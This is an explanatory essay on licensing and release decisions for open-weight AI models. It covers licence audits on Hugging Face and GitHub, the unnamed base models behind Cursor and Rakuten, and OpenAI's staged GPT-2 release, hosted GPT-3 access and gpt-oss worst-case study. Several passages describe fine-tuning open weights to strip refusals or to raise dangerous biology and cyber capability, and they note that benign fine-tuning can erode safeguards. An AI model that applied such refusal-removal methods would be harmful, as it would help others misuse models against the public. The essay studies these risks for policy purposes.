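Meta asks people to report violations by email, as Salesforce did with CTRL. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index that scores AI companies on what they disclose, gives Meta zero points on explaining how it handles reports of misuse. Meta also did not disclose which outside products or government contracts used its models most. The ChatBIT paper had been out for at least four months when Reuters reported Meta's objection.

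### Closed models, then open weights again

In April 2026 Axios' *Scoop* reported that Meta would keep some of its largest new models proprietary and offer open versions of others later, after checking that they did not add new safety risks. The first of the new models, Muse Spark, was closed, and keeping the weights gave Meta control over users that the Llama licence could not. *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes the closed release as a turn away from the Llama strategy.

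There is little sign that breaches of the licence caused the change. Axios reported that Llama 4 had fallen well behind rival models and that Meta wanted to catch up. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* likewise describes the closed models as an attempt to chase Anthropic and OpenAI.

The same commercial considerations soon led Meta back to openness. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Constellation Research attributes the return to the rising cost of running AI models and to businesses' wish to control the models they use.

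Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence, which has none of the Llama licence's use restrictions, user limits or naming rules. If the ChatBIT researchers fine-tuned Glimmer for the same purpose, they would not breach its licence. By choosing this licence, Meta gave up the right to object that it had used against the PLA, but businesses can adopt Glimmer with very little legal work.

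Meta published the larger model on 15 October under a new Muse Model License. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. It does not specify which developers have to pay.

The announcement deals with misuse separately from the licence. Meta gave the model extra safety training because open weights carry additional risks, and reported that the model met the thresholds in the company's safety framework. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced that developers could fine-tune the model with TorchTitan, a training library. Lyu and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat on even harmless maths problems could weaken its refusals, so Meta's safety results may not hold for versions other developers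 make.

The size of Muse Spark Open may restrain casual users more than its terms do. Its 816 billion weights take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each. Meta ran it on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, but training needs more memory than running. So most people who want to fine-tune it will probably have to rent machines, and the rental company can close their accounts.

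## Audits of Hugging Face and GitHub: how often licence terms survive copying

Meta could object to ChatBIT and Heretic's models because their developers had made their work public. A licence term can also disappear without any dispute, when somebody builds on a model and labels the result with a different licence. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have carried out three audits of how often this happens among datasets and models on Hugging Face and the GitHub programs that use them.

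### A chain of three licences

Suppose a university publishes a dataset of customer complaints and good replies under CC BY-NC 4.0, which requires credit and forbids commercial use. A hobbyist uses it to fine-tune a base model released under a Responsible AI Licence, and uploads the result to Hugging Face. A programmer then writes a help-desk application that loads the hobbyist's model, and publishes the application on GitHub under the MIT licence.

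| Step | What the publisher should pass on | How the next user can lose sight of it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The university's name, the licence and the ban on commercial use | The hobbyist does not name the dataset on the model's page |
| Fine-tuned model | The base model's licence and use restrictions, and the source of the training data | The hobbyist labels the model MIT or leaves the licence field empty |
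| Application | A note that MIT covers only the program, with the model's licence beside it | The programmer adds only an MIT licence file |

A shop owner who finds the application sees "MIT" on its GitHub page and may conclude that everything in it is free for commercial use. The label is correct for the programmer's code, but the shop would also be running a model that has use restrictions and was trained on data the university offered only for non-commercial use. It is unsettled whether the university's limit applies to the model, and the shop owner is unlikely to know to ask a lawyer about it because nobody mentioned the dataset.

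### From models to applications

For *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected records of about 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models in April 2025 and linked the popular models to almost 140,000 GitHub projects. They linked datasets to models using the training data that developers listed on their models' pages.

To link models to applications, the researchers picked 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python files containing each model's full name. A name can appear in a comment or in disabled code, so they converted each file into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure, and searched it for about 11,000 known ways of loading a model. They then used a program called ScanCode to identify the licences in each project's files.

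Jewitt and colleagues could classify both licences for 362,424 links between a model and an application. They judged that 128,568 of these links (35.5%) broke the model's terms, nearly always because the model's licence had restrictions and the application's licence was permissive. Only 0.4% of links from models with an AI-specific licence, a category that includes RAILs and Llama's licence, went to an application with the same kind of licence.

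The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on Jewitt and colleagues' assumption that an application using a model with an AI-specific licence has to include that licence's terms. When they applied an earlier study's compatibility rules instead, the rate was 1.1%, and with the European Commission's it was 3.2%. Changes from an AI-specific licence to a permissive one account for 109,214 of the 128,568 conflicts. Without them, the rate under Jewitt and colleagues' own rules would be 5.3%.

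Their rule is debatable because BLOOM's flow-down clause applies to people who distribute the model or offer it as a service, and it exempts accompanying scripts. Many applications only name the model in a line of code and download the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs them. A programmer who publishes only a script may therefore have had no duty to pass on the terms, whereas one who includes the weights, or runs the application for customers, does have that duty. The audit does not separate these cases, so it is better evidence that an application's label rarely warns people about the model's restrictions than it is of how many developers breached a licence.

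### Permissive labels without the licence text

Permissive licences should be the easiest to follow, since they require little more than keeping the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether the text and notice were there to begin with. Their audit, published in February 2026, used records of Hugging Face models from August 2025.

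They assembled 124,278 chains, each leading from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of them, all three parts were labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3. The table shows what they found in those chains.

| | Number examined | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

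The researchers looked only in files with likely names, such as LICENSE or README. In a check of 1,089 repositories, this method missed every licence in 6.4% of them, too few to explain the gap between models and applications. A likelier cause is the design of the two sites. GitHub users expect a licence file in every project, while Hugging Face users put a label in the model card's header. Large organisations do no better than hobbyists. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 leading organisations, only seven had both the licence text and a notice.

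Jewitt and colleagues warn that without these files people may have no valid permission to reuse a model. This warning seems overstated when the person who chose the label also owns the rights, because a developer who marks their own model "MIT" has told everyone that they may use it, and would have trouble suing someone who relied on that. The risk is greater when the uploader had no rights to give. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under an MIT label although the rights holders had never agreed to it.

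The February audit also checked whether the few existing notices were kept in later work. Models trained on a dataset with a complete licence and notice kept the notice in 16 of 58 cases. Applications kept a model's notice in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75%. The researchers searched for the notice's exact words, so they would have missed a credit phrased differently, and some of the applications may not have contained any of the model's files. Even so, these developers had only a line of text to copy, while a RAIL's list of forbidden uses is longer and much less familiar.

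### Unknown licences and missing restrictions

The third audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), traced licences through whole chains of datasets, models and applications. Of the 232,270 chains, 62.3% included at least one component with no known licence. In 91,067 chains (39%), a component with an unknown licence was followed by one with a definite licence. For example, Facebook's image model ConvNeXt is available under Apache 2.0, but its training dataset, ImageNet-1K, has no declared licence on Hugging Face. By default, nobody but the owner has permission to copy a work without a licence.

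"Unknown" here includes datasets whose licence field is "other", some of which may have their own terms that the researchers could not classify. The number of chains also overstates the number of separate bad decisions, because one model can appear in many chains. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that many programs use to process text, lists 21 training datasets and appears in 1,656 applications, so it alone accounts for up to 34,776 chains, about 15% of the total. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the steps in which an unlicensed dataset led to a model with a licence, so the owners of a few dozen popular datasets could fix much of the problem by stating their terms.

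Jewitt and colleagues report that, in the 87,639 chains where all three parts had a known licence, permissive licences survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while each type of licence with stronger conditions survived less than 7% of the time. The 95.1% figure is weak evidence that anybody checked the dataset's licence, because 90.6% of all the licences in GitHub projects in the 2025 audit were permissive. A programmer who ignored the dataset's licence and chose the usual one would nearly always match a permissive licence by default.

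AI-specific licences survived the step from model to application in 4.2% of cases. BigCode made permission to use StarCoder, its programming model, conditional on use restrictions, but of the 321 applications that use StarCoder and have a known licence, 314 show no AI-specific licence. Copyleft licences, which require derivatives to carry the same terms, survived this step in 39.0% of cases. Programmers have used them for decades, and companies have software that warns about them. Some of these cases may also be coincidences, since an application counts even if its author chose a copyleft licence for other reasons.

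Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need compliance to combine the licence with a contract or gated access. If the hobbyist in the help-desk example gated the model, everyone who installed the application would have to request access on Hugging Face before the program could download the weights. The shop owner would then see the model's terms, whatever the programmer had written on GitHub. This would stop working once somebody uploaded an ungated copy.

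### Lost labels and forbidden uses

None of the audits examined what people did with the models, so they cannot show how many users broke the licence restrictions. StarCoder's 314 applications without an AI-specific licence may all do harmless things like completing lines of code, which BigCode built the model for, and one of the seven that kept such a licence could be used to write malware. A RAIL's author mostly wants to prevent harmful uses, and the licence label is only a means of telling people which uses are restricted. The audits measured whether that label was still visible at the end of the chain, which is evidence about how many users could have known of the restrictions.

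The samples leave out much of the software where a breach would matter most. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face name their training datasets, and tracing a licence from dataset to application requires that information. The applications are public projects written in Python, so a company's private program for screening job applicants would not be among them. Developers who disclose their training data may be more careful than others, or they may have less to lose, so it is hard to tell which way this selection skews the results.

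### Cursor, Rakuten and the unnamed base model

Two disputes in March 2026 began after companies did not name the model they had built on. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 and advertised its "frontier-level coding intelligence". According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer known as Fynn intercepted the program's network traffic within hours and found in it the name of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

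Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on a Kimi model from Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model. This share has little bearing on the licence, because Cursor still started from Moonshot's weights, however much it trained them afterwards.

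Kimi K2.5 has a modified MIT licence, which requires a company to credit the model if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). VentureBeat put Cursor's value at $29.3 billion, so its revenue had probably passed the second threshold. But Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reposted, and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The partnership may have had different terms on crediting the model, so it is unclear whether Cursor broke any.

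An auditor who saw only the missing name would have wrongly suspected unauthorised use. Cursor's customers learned from the exposure where the model came from, but the business relationship continued. In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which is also based on Kimi K2.5, according to Digital Applied.

The Japanese online retailer Rakuten released a model called Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March. A government programme paid part of the training cost. In its press release, Rakuten (2026) called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model and credited "the best from the open source community", without naming anyone. *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that within hours developers found the entry "deepseek_v3" in the model's configuration file.

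That entry identifies the model's architecture, and in principle Rakuten could have trained new weights from scratch with the same design. A derivative by another developer suggests otherwise. TylorShine, in *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR*, describes combining three sets of weights like this:

DeepSeek-R1-0528 + (RakutenAI-3.0 − DeepSeek-V3-0324)

The subtraction is meant to isolate what Rakuten's training added, much as Stanford's weight difference isolated what fine-tuning added to LLaMA. It makes sense only if Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights.

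Rakuten's obligations to DeepSeek depend on which version of V3 it used. The original, from December 2024, had an MIT licence for the code and DeepSeek's own licence for the weights, according to a commenter in *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum. The weights licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, has a flow-down clause like BLOOM's, so Rakuten would have had to pass on a list of forbidden uses. Rakuten chose Apache 2.0, which has no such list. In March 2025 DeepSeek released an improved V3 under the MIT licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025). If Rakuten used this version, which is the one in TylorShine's formula, it only had to keep DeepSeek's copyright notice and the licence text.

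KOCPC, a small technology site, reports that Rakuten deleted DeepSeek's MIT licence file and added a NOTICE file. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* also says that Rakuten deleted the licence. A search found no established news outlet confirming either claim.

Public exposure led to fewer changes at Rakuten than at Cursor. In its model card, Rakuten still thanked the open-source community in general terms in late July, four months later, and did not mention DeepSeek. Other people's labels for the model are no more reliable. TylorShine named the DeepSeek models but labelled the combined model Apache 2.0, and LLM Reference's catalogue entry, *Rakuten AI 3.0* (2026), lists Rakuten's model under the Llama 3 licence.

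The two disputes also did not make other companies careful to give credit. On 2 September the Saudi company HUMAIN launched HUMAIN M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". Commenters noticed that it had the same name and number of weights as M3 from the Chinese company MiniMax. Huxiu reports that Sultan Alfaifi, who had announced the model, then confirmed that it was based on MiniMax's.

### Automatic licence checks

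For the 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues also built LicenseRec, a prototype that detects licence conflicts and suggests a remedy. For each licence L that a project inherits, it looks up C(L), the set of licences that the project could use without a conflict. If the project inherits n licences, the acceptable choices are those in every set:

C(L₁) ∩ C(L₂) ∩ … ∩ C(Lₙ)

If no licence is compatible with every component, the developer has to replace a model or dataset. LicenseRec found at least one acceptable licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications and 78.0% of those between datasets and models.

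In theory, developers could resolve these conflicts. Nobody has tested whether they would follow the suggestions, and many would dislike them, because a programmer who swaps MIT for a licence with use restrictions can no longer call the program open source. For the help-desk application, keeping MIT for the code and putting the model's licence in a separate file would be simpler. That would resolve the conflict with the RAIL but not with the university's ban on commercial use. If the ban applies to the model, the programmer has to find another model or ask the university for permission.

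LicenseRec also relies on the labels that developers enter, so it gives wrong answers when those labels are wrong. Missing information is a bigger obstacle, since only 29.6% of Hugging Face models in the February audit named a base model, and about a quarter as many named their training data. An automatic check would therefore work better for use restrictions, which a model usually inherits from its base, than for limits on datasets.

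In the July study, Jewitt and colleagues ask Hugging Face and GitHub to display the licences of everything a project builds on, and to warn developers when those licences conflict. Two standard formats for listing software components, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX, can already record the whole chain from dataset to application, but no tool fills them in automatically. A warning at upload seems the most promising of these ideas because it would reach developers who never read licences, most of whom probably drop restrictions through haste or ignorance. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin could still avoid the warning by leaving the base-model field empty.

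### Tracing a model through its weights

When a developer hides the source, investigators can compare the weights themselves. Take the same matrix from two models with the same architecture, W₁ and W₂, and calculate

d = ‖W₁ − W₂‖ / ‖W₂‖

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the matrix. For an exact copy, d is 0. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so d stays small. If two teams trained their models separately, the weights are largely unrelated, and for matrices of similar overall size d comes out near √2, or about 1.4. Anyone with enough storage could run this comparison on Rakuten's model and both versions of DeepSeek V3.

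A copier can defeat this test by reordering the model's internal units, which moves the weights around without changing the model's answers. A better tool would first have to find the matching order. The test also needs both sets of weights, and Cursor had not published Composer 2's, so Fynn had to search the network traffic for a name. A new model trained on another model's answers has no matching weights, although BLOOM's licence is written to cover that case too.

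Tracing would help most with breaches visible in a published file, such as the removal of licence restrictions from a fine-tuned copy of StarCoder uploaded to Hugging Face.

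## OpenAI's gpt-oss and hosted fine-tuning: release decisions that do not rely on advice

Comparing weights can expose a breach only after it has happened. A developer can also plan for breaches by deciding what to publish on the assumption that some people will ignore every request and licence term. OpenAI has tried this in different ways since 2019. It delayed the release of GPT-2, kept GPT-3 on its own computers, and published gpt-oss after testing how dangerous somebody could make it.

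### GPT-2 and the limits of delay

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to forge news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. The company released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. It wanted time to study the risks and see how people used each version before releasing the next.

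OpenAI added a sentence to GPT-2's permissive licence asking people to use the model responsibly and to label its output. Shevlane, who followed the release for his thesis, knows of no attempt to enforce it. An OpenAI employee told him that the company had considered using licences to prevent misuse, but they would be unenforceable in much of the world.

A delay works only if every other group that can build an equivalent model also waits, because someone with bad intentions needs only one copy. If 20 groups could build the model and each had an independent 5% chance of publishing it in any given month, the chance that none would publish for a month is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Over three months, it is about 5%.

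Shevlane explains why AI researchers find it hard to wait for one another. They work in hundreds of organisations, nearly 500 of which had papers at one large conference in 2020. Universities have little power to hold back staff whose careers depend on publishing. GPT-2 also used known methods, so the main obstacle to copying it was the cost of computing. Google removed that obstacle for several groups by giving them free time on its chips, which it wanted researchers to use instead of NVIDIA's.

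One recipient was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, who spent about 200 hours making a copy of GPT-2 with $43,000 worth of free computing. In June 2019 he announced that he would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy called him but did not quite persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then argued that GPT-2 itself mattered less than establishing a habit of caution before more dangerous models arrived. Leahy kept his copy private, and it later turned out to be much weaker than the original.

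An appeal had worked on someone who had publicly invited argument, but two graduate students at Brown University never discussed their plans with OpenAI's policy team, and in August they published a copy of the full-sized model. Salesforce released CTRL the following month, relying only on the request in its README to restrain users. But Hugging Face, NVIDIA and the Israeli company AI21 held back similar models. Shevlane thinks waiting was easier for companies because their managers worry about bad publicity and can overrule researchers.

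Shevlane estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded something comparable to the full GPT-2. It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. Solaiman and colleagues report that people on public forums discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little ability to do it, while governments and organised criminals were much harder to observe. By November OpenAI had concluded that secrecy was no longer workable because motivated people could reproduce the model.

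A developer who delays a release also has to keep the weights secure until then. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stability AI, which offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted service began.

### Supervised access to GPT-3

GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large as the largest GPT-2 and took over 100 times as much computation to train. This put it out of reach of students with free computing time. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering it as a hosted service. Users sent in text and received the model's continuation, but not its weights.

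According to Shevlane, developers needed OpenAI's approval before they launched an application built on GPT-3, and staff could ask for test accounts to check that the application followed the rules. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for people to read, so OpenAI built programs to look for particular kinds of misuse, such as political propaganda. The company could cut off anyone who broke the rules, whether or not they had read them.

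But misuse often depends on context that the provider cannot see. In 2020 Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, had GPT-3 write self-help posts and published them without saying that they were machine-written. One reached the top of Hacker News, a technology forum. Porr had no account and sent his prompts through a doctoral student who had one. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr stopped after two weeks because he had made his point. The posts looked like ordinary blog posts, so a program scanning the text would have been unlikely to flag them.

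Supervision also becomes much less effective once people can get a similar model elsewhere. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company's lead over imitators would last "a year, at best". EleutherAI, the research group that Leahy helped to lead, released GPT-J in summer 2021 and a model with 20 billion weights in February 2022. GPT-3 was almost nine times larger than the second model, but GPT-J was enough for Kilcher's 4chan bots.

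### gpt-oss and its two-sentence policy

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has about 117 billion weights and fits on a single data-centre graphics card. The smaller can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

Both gpt-oss models come with an Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy. OpenAI's *Usage Policy* has two sentences. In the first, OpenAI hopes that people will use its tools safely, responsibly and democratically, and in the second the user agrees "to comply with all applicable law". Users already had to do that, so the policy forbids nothing new. Someone who fine-tunes gpt-oss to write insulting but lawful posts complies with it. Meta's policy for Llama, by contrast, has a long list of forbidden uses.

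OpenAI did not expect the policy to stop determined attackers. It acknowledged that attackers could fine-tune the models to remove refusals or to make them better at causing harm, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before the release, OpenAI tried to find out how much such an attacker could achieve. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that earlier safety reports on open models measured how often the published version refused harmful requests, even though an attacker can change that version before using it.

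The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. This budget is generous, given that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

Wallace and colleagues then simulated the attacker by training gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing harmful requests, and training it further to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI has not released the resulting models.

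The study tested whether these models reached the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers used the closed model o3 as a reference point because OpenAI had already judged it to be below High. They also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much it would add to what anyone could already download.

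| Tests of the altered gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | About level or slightly better on three tests, clearly better on the fourth |
| Biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Cybersecurity tests | No better on any test | Not compared |

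The altered model was good at answering written questions about biology, but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any exercises on a simulated computer network without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and stopping too early.

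OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. That conclusion and the model's small gain over existing open models contributed to the decision to release it.

SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the study's method. They saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. Outsiders therefore improved the tests, but OpenAI set the threshold, judged the results and made the release decision.

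### The argument for assuming disobedience

The reasoning behind the release has four steps:

1. OpenAI cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.
2. Some of those people will ignore the usage policy.
3. A few of them may have the skill and money to remove the model's safeguards and make it more dangerous.
4. OpenAI should therefore release the model only if the consequences would be acceptable even then.

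The first premise is hard to dispute, and copies of GPT-4chan survived after a platform blocked the original. The second also has good evidence behind it, since people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. The third is more speculative, because someone with a million dollars and a team of engineers may have better ways to do harm. But even a small chance matters, because a single success could be catastrophic.

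The hardest part is deciding which harms are acceptable. OpenAI's study covered only biology and cybersecurity. It did not measure how useful gpt-oss would be for harassment or spam, although somebody will almost certainly fine-tune it for both. By releasing the model, OpenAI in effect accepted such harms in return for benefits like cheaper and more private AI for health care.

Advice is also compatible with this argument, as long as the release does not depend on it. For example, OpenAI warns developers not to show users the model's unfiltered intermediate reasoning, because it may contain false or unsafe material. This warning is useful to careful developers, even though malicious ones will ignore it.

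### Better fine-tuning and stronger models

Let M be the highest level of dangerous capability that anyone will ever get from the published weights, and T the threshold for High. A safe release requires

M < T

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss themselves, and the highest capability they reached was below OpenAI's threshold. Others may be able to reach a higher level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their software tools were simple, and that other methods might have got more out of the model. Anyone with a copy of gpt-oss from 2025 can also apply better fine-tuning methods to it as they are developed.

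On the other hand, the researchers had OpenAI's best training methods, which most attackers lack. In cybersecurity they tried several alternatives, and none improved the results by more than four percentage points. Both facts make a large gap between m and M less likely in the near term, though they are weak evidence about methods that nobody has invented yet. Developers cannot rely on built-in protections to compensate for such a gap, because *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards trained into open weights have tended to erode under further training.

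The comparison with other open models has a different weakness, which is that part of the case for releasing gpt-oss depended on what other companies had just released. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study, and their strong results supported the conclusion that gpt-oss would add little.

If every developer reasons this way, the risk can grow a lot even though no single release adds much. Suppose ten developers, one after another, each release a model that scores three points higher on a test of dangerous skills than the best one available. Each can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but together they have raised the level by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. A fixed threshold helps, but other companies need not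 adopt OpenAI's, so this approach faces the same coordination problem that undermined GPT-2's staged release.

The threshold may soon rule out many open releases. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, a more dangerous level than High. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Thirteen months earlier, o3 and gpt-oss could not get through a simulated network unaided. Publishing the weights of a model like Astra would fail the test that gpt-oss passed, regardless of its usage policy.

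### Hosted fine-tuning

OpenAI added hosted fine-tuning to its GPT-3 service in December 2021, according to Shevlane, so that customers could adapt the model without receiving its weights. Varshney and colleagues had worried that developers lose control of a model once other people can adapt it, but with hosted fine-tuning the adaptation happens on the developer's own systems.

OpenAI does not offer gpt-oss through this service, and leaves users to fine-tune it with tools of their choice. One option is a service like Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched in October 2025. Tinker's users choose an open-weight model and write their own training programs, and the company's computers carry out the training. Users can then download the tuned weights.

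| | gpt-oss on the user's own machine | Tinker | GPT-3 through OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the training | The user | Thinking Machines | OpenAI |
| Who can inspect the data | The user | The user and Thinking Machines | The user and OpenAI |
| Who can hold the tuned weights | The user | The user and Thinking Machines | OpenAI |
| What the provider can do about misuse | Nothing | Refuse a job or close the account; downloaded weights keep working | Refuse a job, withdraw the tuned model or close the account |

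Thinking Machines therefore has a chance to stop a harmful project on Tinker during training, but not after the user has downloaded the result. A user it turned away could also get the same open-weight model and train it on rented machines elsewhere. OpenAI could refuse a GPT-3 user more effectively, because nobody else could supply the weights.

Inspecting the training data does not catch every problem. Lyu and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo, another closed OpenAI model, less safe by fine-tuning it on school maths problems that a reviewer would have considered harmless. A provider also has to test the tuned model and keep monitoring how people use it.

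### What supervision costs

A provider can only monitor for misuse by reading what users write or scanning it with software. In 2021 OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. The game's developers added a filter at OpenAI's request. Players complained about the loss of privacy and about false alarms, such as the filter flagging the phrase "8-year-old laptop".

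The choice matters more for a hospital team that wants to fine-tune a model on discharge letters. To use a hosted service, the team would have to send patients' records to another company, which may be illegal or require a lengthy contract. If it fine-tunes gpt-oss instead, the records can stay in the hospital.

Independent researchers lose access too. While OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, it shared them with only four partner organisations, under legal agreements or through a secure connection. Rowan Zellers, who led the development of Grover, a model for writing and detecting fake news, told Shevlane that restricting access was the greater danger, because other researchers could not work on defences. The GPT-3 service was an improvement because OpenAI could let researchers test the model without trusting them with a copy. But they could not examine its internal workings, and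 by default they saw only the five most likely options for each next word or word fragment. Leahy, who had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, later supported an open version of GPT-3 so that researchers with little money could study how it worked.

OpenAI's rules also excluded some lawful users. In early 2022, people could register only from countries the company had approved, and developers could not build political applications. A campaign group that wanted help writing leaflets, even honest ones, would have had to use another model. OpenAI could change these rules at any time, and a business that had built its product on GPT-3 would have had to adapt or close.

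Hosting makes large models available to people who could not run them themselves. Leahy told Shevlane that the hardware for a model of GPT-3's size cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while OpenAI's customers paid a few cents per thousand words. This advantage matters less for a model like gpt-oss-20b, which a user can run on a home computer.
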